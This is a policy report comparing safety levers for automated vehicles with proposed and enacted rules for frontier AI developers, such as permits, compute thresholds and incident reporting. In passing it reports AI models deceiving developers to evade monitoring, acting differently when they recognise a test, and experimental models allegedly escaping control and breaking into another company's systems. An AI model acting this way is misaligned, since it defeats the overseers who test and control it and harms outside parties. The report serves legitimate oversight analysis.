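# Safety levers used on automated driving and their counterparts for frontier AI developers

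## How automated vehicles are regulated and what a frontier AI developer is

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies in both industries build machine-learning systems that can harm people who never chose to use them, and both face outsiders who want them to take more care. A lever is any means by which someone outside a company can make it act more safely. Governments hold the most familiar levers on vehicle makers, such as permits, crash reporting and recalls, while courts, insurers, investors and standards bodies hold others. The levers on AI developers are newer. According to Brookings, governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments until California enacted SB 53 in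 September 2025.

A crash is visible, happens in one place, and can be counted by anyone, but many AI failures have none of these properties. This difference affects every comparison between the two fields. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report a model that deceives its own developer to get past monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such deception leaves no visible damage, and the developer may be the only party able to notice it. There is also no single scene for an investigator to visit, as there is after a crash, because copies of one model can run in many data centres at once. Crash counts have faults too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, collects crash reports from manufacturers under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but it does not collect miles driven under that order, so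 a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The important distinction for regulators is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver count as an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

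Level 3 does not fit neatly into this scheme because a driver must take over when the system reaches its limits, which is not required at Level 4. The robotaxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin are Level 4, and Level 5 vehicles are still in development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, with its Autopilot software engaged, drove under a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot was driver assistance rather than automated driving, so the law still treated Brown as the driver. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recounts the three investigations that followed. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver. NHTSA concluded that Brown was also at fault, because he would have seen the truck if he had been looking.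 The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, then used the car's data to reconstruct the journey. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 and a half of about 40 minutes, and his hands were off the wheel for 37 of those. The board's staff established that the car had failed to detect the truck, but could not establish why.

An ADS mostly removes the question of who was supposed to be watching. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer in public policy, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that at Level 4 the operator and developer bear total responsibility. The other problem in the Brown case, finding the cause inside the software, remains. Investigators there had a location, a witness and a sensor log, and still could not find it. Anyone investigating a failure of a large AI model faces the same problem, often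 without the location or the witness.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate their use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates defects and can require recalls. States license drivers, make and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and handle insurance liability. This division is easy to apply when a human drives, but harder to apply to an automated driving system (ADS), because the system is part of the vehicle and also does the driving.

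Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. This has little effect on state rules for automated driving, because no federal standard covers how well an ADS must drive. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven NHTSA rulemakings on automated vehicles. Only one had reached a final rule by March 2026, and it concerns protecting occupants in a crash. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles, with different rules on testing, commercial service and backup drivers.

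The gap may narrow. In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that a first national performance standard was being developed, supported by a three-year, $5 million partnership. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to submit safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and would override state bans on deployment. The Eno Center for Transportation considers passage unlikely in the current session, according to its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

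### Self-certification and type approval

American manufacturers declare for themselves that a vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator acts afterwards. This is self-certification. NHTSA does not certify vehicles or issue approvals; it has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968 instead. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority checks that a design meets set requirements before anyone may sell it. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, sets the two side by side. For automated driving it lists EU rules covering three uses of fully automated vehicles, plus a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The American column reads "None". (A broader UN regulation on automated driving dates from 2026.)

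A US robotaxi company certifies the seat belts, mirrors and brake hoses, but not how the vehicle drives. Companies need prior federal permission mainly when they want an exemption from vehicle safety standards. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals will usually need one, because some standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer can get an exemption for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA had granted one such exemption for an automated vehicle by March 2026.

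The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends this arrangement. It points out that detailed engineering standards take too long to write for software that changes weekly. NHTSA, for example, began work on a safety standard for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued it in 2010. Congress also gave the agency a general power over safety defects, which it can use without a specific rule or an injury. The commentary offers this combination of fixed standards and broad oversight as a model for other fast-moving technologies. However, defect oversight depends on somebody noticing the defect. NHTSA had 758 complaints on file by the time it wrote to Tesla in May 2022 about cars braking hard for no apparent reason, but a regulator of AI models could not count on receiving such complaints.

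### What makes a company a frontier developer

A large AI model has no outward sign as obvious as an empty driver's seat, so lawmakers use the number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies fall under the law. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. These laws regulate the maker and contain little that resembles a state's control over who drives a vehicle and where.

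Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called it an imperfect proxy for risk and warned that better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires. Evidence of this came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report, adds that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A forum post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so by the statute's method the models fall below its 10^26 threshold.

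Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, a single training run above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But many of the company's duties concern its "frontier models", and a model trained below the threshold is not one, even if it is capable. Those duties may therefore not cover the company's newest model.

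A lower compute threshold would cover too many models. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028. NHTSA avoids having to choose a threshold in its crash-reporting order by listing the companies that must report and adding others when it sees fit. A list would also be workable for AI because there are so few frontier developers, though a new entrant could go unlisted for a while.

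### Safety frameworks and internal use

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. They also explain how test results affect decisions about development and release. SB 53 made this voluntary practice mandatory for large developers, who must write, publish and comply with a framework.

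SB 53's approach is weaker than the self-certification used for cars. A car maker vouches for its own compliance with a standard that the government wrote, whereas under SB 53 the developer also writes the standard. The statute lists topics that the developer's framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer decides where those thresholds lie.

Most vehicle levers apply when a product reaches the road or the showroom. The equivalent point for a model would be its release, but internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins earlier. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts the company's progress. According to another Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last points on those charts represent three unreleased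 models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above the best one on sale.

A prototype car on a private test track endangers only the people there. An AI model used inside its developer may be writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor, and the controls that contain it are also software. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. These summaries are confidential, and developers have to publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties.

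Outsiders therefore see little of what happens inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges this and proposes figures that developers could publish. METR, an independent evaluator, got unusual access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

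### Earlier comparisons

Missy Cummings, an automation engineer who had recently served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, published *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. She started from the premise that language models and driving systems both make statistical guesses, about the next word or the next steering input. From this she argued that automation moves human error from driving to programming, that failures are hard to predict, and that statistical estimates are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. She added that models need constant maintenance, and that their effects on the surrounding system matter as much as their individual mistakes. As an example of such effects, she cited 20 robotaxis that lost their wireless connection and jammed a street.

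Cummings contrasted cars, which can kill, with language models, which may merely produce nonsense. That contrast is now outdated, because by 2026 AI agents were acting on computer systems, and Anthropic was measuring how well it could oversee and interrupt them on its own. The points about unpredictable failure and maintenance hold up better, since developers revise models as often as car companies revise software.

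Cummings wanted regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them, and she opposed a ban or even a pause. A robotaxi's boundary is its operational design domain, which an official can draw on a map. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but publishing these does not prevent the model from operating outside them.

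### Five questions for any lever

Safety levers as different as permits and insurance policies are hard to compare, especially across two industries, so this report compares them using five questions. Tesla's December 2023 recall serves as the example. After an NHTSA investigation, the company recalled about two million vehicles to update Autopilot.

1. What triggers it? A defect, a breach of a standard or an unreasonable safety risk can trigger a recall, so the product is usually in use already. A compute threshold takes effect during training, before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

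2. Does it attach to a company, a product or an event? A recall attaches to a product, a permit to a company and a crash report to an event. A lever can miss its target by attaching to the wrong one, as the capable Claude models below California's threshold show.

3. What evidence does it demand? The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount. NHTSA can request information from a manufacturer and obtain equipment to test for itself, whereas METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show.

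4. Who can act on it, and how fast? NHTSA's investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months. Anthropic's three unreleased models appeared within four, so an inquiry at that pace could easily outlast the model that prompted it.

5. What does non-compliance cost? A recall obliges the manufacturer to pay for the remedy, which for faulty software may be no more than an update over the air. Losing permission to operate is another matter, as General Motors found when California suspended the permits of its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2023.

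## Permits: California's driverless permits and proposals to license frontier AI

A permit allows a company to test or operate its vehicles, and the government can revoke it. Unlike a recall, a permit takes effect before a vehicle reaches the road, and the company has to supply the evidence. California has the most detailed permit system for driverless vehicles in the United States. In December 2026, no American law required frontier AI developers to hold a similar permit. Several bills would create such a requirement, and the federal government had already asked one developer to hold back a model.

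### The three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits, which a manufacturer must obtain in order. The first allows testing with a safety driver in the vehicle, the second allows testing without one, and the third allows commercial deployment. The state revised the requirements on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. California had previously barred heavy autonomous vehicles from its roads. The law firm Covington puts the total required before driverless commercial deployment at 100,000 miles for light vehicles and one million for heavy ones, including 200,000 in California.

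The manufacturer must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas listed by the DMV. Officials evaluate its substance and can bring in outside technical help. For nearly a decade, by contrast, NHTSA has only invited manufacturers to submit safety self-assessments. Most sent high-level descriptions, and the agency neither approved them nor commented on them. Some commenters objected that California's requirement went beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case in the UL 4600 standard, but the DMV kept it.

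The DMV has a lot of discretion over permits. It must approve a testing application that is "sufficient", and it decides what is sufficient. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must give public notice and find that testing has shown no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, a phrase the regulations do not define. A permit covers only the operation that the DMV approved. Seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of the week the vehicles run, require a permit modification, which brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

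The sanctions come in grades:

- Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and it has 72 hours to respond.
- The DMV can demand information about risky behaviour or unpermitted operation.
- It can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles run.
- It can suspend or revoke the permit.

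The new rules' intermediate restrictions let the DMV order a company to cut its fleet. In August 2023, before these rules, the department had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's robotaxis collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and Cruise agreed.

A robotaxi business needs a DMV permit and must also meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers. Covington notes that the 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. The two agencies can reach different views of the same company. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge fares at all hours across San Francisco, despite the city's objections. A week later, the DMV made its request about Cruise's fleet.

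The 2026 rules may not survive intact. The California Teamsters have promised to challenge them in court. Covington points out that some of the design requirements, such as a light showing that the ADS is engaged, may regulate matters that federal law reserves for NHTSA.

### What 50,000 miles can show

The test mileage proves little about how often a vehicle will crash. Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance p of crashing in every mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a crash is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). After n crash-free miles, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

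For 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is one in about 16,700 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so a crash-free test phase is statistically compatible with a vehicle that crashes 30 times as often as a human. The rules don't require the test miles to be crash-free, and a single crash raises the bound to about one in 10,500 miles.

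The requirement catches very bad systems. A vehicle that crashed every 10,000 miles on average would have less than a 1% chance of finishing the phase without a crash. But one that crashed every 100,000 miles, five times the human rate, would have about a 61% chance. Combining the two phases improves the bound to one crash in about 33,000 miles, though this is optimistic, since the safety driver may have prevented some crashes in the first phase. For a heavy vehicle, 500,000 miles without a crash give a bound of one in about 167,000 miles.

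*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to deaths, which are far rarer than crashes. A company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated vehicles kill no more often than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 5,500 times the distance California requires for one phase. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it, and the calculation holds only if the software doesn't change in the meantime.

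So the test mileage only screens out vehicles that drive very badly. Some of the stronger evidence can come from the safety case, which should explain what the vehicle does in situations too rare to appear in testing. The rest comes after deployment, when miles accumulate much faster. The 2026 rules require companies to report miles travelled as well as collisions, so the DMV can calculate the crash rates that NHTSA's order does not provide.

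### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

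Cruise's staff met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but connection problems probably kept officials in some of the meetings from seeing the video properly. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. The Public Utilities Commission did not get the full account until 19 October.

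The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it was in effect back at the first stage. On 26 October, Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

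The financial penalties took longer and were small:

- The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in September 2024, because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. Its consent order, which runs for at least two years, also required a corrective action plan and regular reports on Cruise's operations.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions.

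Together these come to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost Cruise much more, because it could no longer run its business in its home city, and General Motors withdrew its funding in December 2024. The suspension also came quickly, 22 days after the crash, whereas NHTSA's defect investigations generally take months.

The Cruise incident supports the doubts about mileage. Cruise had announced its millionth driverless mile in February 2023, twenty times what California now requires in a phase, but that driving had not led it to fix how the car behaved with a person underneath. A good safety case might have, because its writers must ask what the vehicle does after each kind of collision.

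The Cruise case also shows how much a permit depends on honest disclosure. The DMV found out because there was a video and another agency had learned what it showed. If Cruise alone had known, the DMV might have left the permits in place.

### Federal review of AI models and three bills to strengthen it

For AI, something like a permit existed in practice before any law created one. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but then, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The think tank says the administration cleared the model for broad release in July. It regards this as government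 approval in effect.

A voluntary review is weaker than a permit because the developer has no statutory standard to meet and no permit to lose if it refuses. Three proposals in Congress would give the review a legal basis. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None was law as of December 2026. The table compares them with two other proposals, California's SB 27 and a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

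| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main power over models | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Announced 3 December | Developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government sets safety standards and can block release or limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |
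| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised bill | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| SB 27 (California Sen. Becker) | Introduced 7 December | State can cap computing power for self-improvement and delay internal use | Independent evaluators |
| Amodei's plan | Published in November, not a bill | Government can block risky training; 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies |

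The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to California's deployment permit. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as Waymo needs a deployment permit before running a commercial service. The requirement applies to release, so a developer could presumably keep using an unapproved model internally.

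The SAFE AI Act would close much of that gap. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. California's DMV controls where a vehicle drives but has no comparable power over how quickly the manufacturer improves it.

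The act's sponsors describe its emergency power as narrow. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would stop models posing a serious and immediate danger, while civil penalties would deal with other violations. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. At the rate Anthropic was producing internal models in late 2026, it would go through several generations before the main provisions applied.

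The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach by licensing inspectors instead of developers. The original version of July 2026, as summarised by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), directed a Commerce Department official to license independent verification organisations. It set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, compared with the roughly $2.1 million that Cruise paid in total. Licensing verifiers means the government doesn't have to hire a large testing staff. But without binding federal safety standards, it is unclear what verifiers would check beyond a company's own commitments.

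*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill, with a general duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, whereas the three published proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. The senators had not released any text by mid-September.

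### SB 27 and compulsory waiting

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate AI development before models are released. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. It mainly targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could devote to such work and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

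Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* says the emergency services office could limit the deployment of frontier models. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office could delay internal deployment of models that automate AI research, and could require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risk. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The legislature will not begin serious work on the bill until 4 January 2027.

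At least one other bill in Sacramento is more restrictive than SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Another bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by adding evaluators inside companies and an emergency shutdown power.

Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger, endorses both AB 1 and SB 27 in *RTFB*, his commentary on their texts. He thinks SB 27 could seriously slow progress, and would not have supported such a bill a year earlier for fear of clumsy implementation. He also reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, has a reservation about caps set as a fraction of total computing power.

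That reservation is reasonable, because a fractional cap slows a company only relative to its own size. A laboratory with 100,000 chips and a 20% cap could use 20,000 of them on self-improvement. If it doubled its chips, it could use 40,000 and still comply. Quarterly revisions would have to make up for that growth. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, since the same coding model may fix a billing system and redesign a training run on the same day.

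In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and give the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. The wait resembles a Californian test phase measured in days instead of miles. Like the mileage, it is weak evidence of safety by itself. Its value depends on what evaluators can do in that time and on who decides whether a model is "much stronger" than the last.

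A company could wait voluntarily, but its competitors might not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, told the press conference reported by White that competition keeps companies from adopting even basic safety practices. Under a compulsory wait, a company would not lose ground to others the law covers, but it could still lose ground to developers beyond the law's reach. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules. Mowshowitz rejects the same charge against the California bills because their restrictions fall on the leading laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage. That answer is persuasive for SB 27's caps, but weaker for a licensing system whose burden might later fall on a smaller company as it approached the frontier.

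### Public roads, internal use and the missing mile

A driving permit works partly because it is clear where public roads begin and end. A manufacturer needs no DMV permit for its own test track, and driving on the street without one would be hard to hide because anyone can see a driverless car there.

Public release is one such boundary for AI regulators, and the MONITOR Act uses it. Internal use doesn't cross that boundary, but it can still affect outsiders. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that experimental models escaped the company's control in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still testing those models, so a permit required only at release would not yet have applied.

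The SAFE AI Act and SB 27 respond by drawing the line at internal deployment. That is a sensible place for it, but internal deployment is hard to define. Training produces a series of usable intermediate versions, and an engineer might try one on a few coding problems long before anyone announces that the model is in use. Officials would need staff on site, or very good records, to know when a developer had crossed the line. Evaluators inside the company would also give officials a source of information other than the company's own presentation, as the DMV had in the Cruise case.

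The second difficulty is that AI has no agreed unit of exposure. For cars, everyone can count miles and compare crash rates, although miles are a crude measure because a mile in central San Francisco differs from a mile of empty motorway. For AI, one could count prompts, tasks or hours of autonomous work, but none of these has a stable relation to danger. Most prompts are harmless, and a few come from people trying to get past the safeguards.

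The arithmetic still works for AI if someone chooses a unit, such as the task. If a model never tries to evade its restrictions in 10,000 test tasks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one attempt in about 3,300 tasks. A developer running a million similar tasks a day could then see up to 300 attempts a day without contradicting the test result. The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, but models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with cars. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, so once somebody finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, failures are no longer independent.

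California's graded sanctions apply to frontier AI better than its use of mileage does. GPT-5.6's limited preview worked much like a cap on fleet size, because it kept the number of users small while officials considered the model. A regulator could similarly restrict a model to certain tasks or keep it off the open internet. Revocation is less consistently effective, because a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published. Blocking a release also doesn't stop copies already in use inside the company, whereas suspending Cruise's permits ended its driverless service in California.

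### Does delay cost lives?

Permits can also do harm by keeping a safer product off the market. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make this case in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017, Congress considered the AV START Act and an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which would have created a federal framework for automated vehicles and overridden some state rules. Both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills' opponents are not to blame for all of those deaths, but argue that excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard" of people whom new technology would have saved.

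They think many of the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the country rest on the same mistaken assumption that the status quo is safe. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. Such a law would very likely override SB 27.

The general argument is serious. Kalra and David Groves modelled it for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing automated vehicles onto the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives over time than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Requiring proof of near-perfection before granting a permit could therefore lead to more deaths.

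But the 278,000 deaths are a poor measure of the harm caused by the bills' failure. Americans drove about 22 trillion miles in those seven years, with roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if automated vehicles had never been involved in a death, preventing 1% of the total would have taken about 220 billion driverless miles. At 60,000 miles a year each, more than half a million robotaxis would have had to be in service from the start of 2018, and nobody could have built that fleet. The technology was holding the industry back at least as much as the law was. Even in Arizona, which had few restrictions, Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe.

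A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, takes the opposite position to R Street's on AI, though it was not written in response. In September, the signatories asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They also asked that Congress leave stronger state laws in place. They cited that summer's incidents of models escaping oversight and the limits of voluntary transparency, which lets companies decide how much to disclose.

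Much of this disagreement depends on whether regulators could correct a mistake afterwards. A bad robotaxi injures people a few at a time, and the DMV took Cruise's off the road in 22 days. In that situation, it is reasonable to allow early deployment if regulators can suspend it quickly. That approach is much less reasonable if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or a model that its developer can no longer switch off. Anyone who considers such failures very unlikely will find Frazier and Thierer's case stronger.

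Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is far shorter than the nine years since the 2017 bills, but it could recur with each much stronger model, and four waits of 90 days would add up to almost a year. For cars, an analyst can estimate the harm from a year's delay using the number of road deaths and the crash records of humans and robotaxis. AI has no comparable baseline for estimating the benefits that a year's delay would postpone or the risk that it would avoid.

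## Mandatory reporting: US crash reports beside California and EU rules for AI incidents

The California DMV learned about the dragging in the Cruise case partly by luck. Mandatory reporting aims to remove the need for luck by requiring companies to tell the regulator about certain events by a deadline, whether or not anyone else noticed them. NHTSA has required this for crashes involving automation since 2021. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already impose similar duties on frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Deciding what counts as an event is difficult for AI because there is often no physical impact.

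### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is an order served on companies the agency selected, not a regulation. Federal vehicle safety law lets NHTSA order any person to file reports or answer questions. Only the companies served have to report, so car owners and dealers do not. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, there are 106 such companies, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and start-ups with small test fleets. The order covers prototypes as well as finished products.

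A company must report a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States, if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the outcome meets one of these thresholds:

| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
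| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, where another vehicle hit it | No report | No report |

The death, injury or air bag deployment can occur in any vehicle involved. The definition of a crash is also broad. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi may count as involved in the crash even though nothing touched it.

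The 30-second window matters because a driving system can hand control back just before an impact. If the rule covered only systems engaged at the moment of collision, it would miss crashes in which the system disengaged one second earlier. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system didn't engage. At 65 miles an hour a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window will include some crashes in which the automation played no part. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, wants five seconds instead, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. A car at the same speed would travel less than 500 feet in that time. NHTSA has kept the longer window to allow for the handover and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the system is driving. This seems the better choice, since the agency can discard irrelevant reports but can't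 examine crashes it doesn't know about.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and an unverified allegation is enough. The company must update its report if it later learns materially new information about a listed fact, such as whether the system was engaged.

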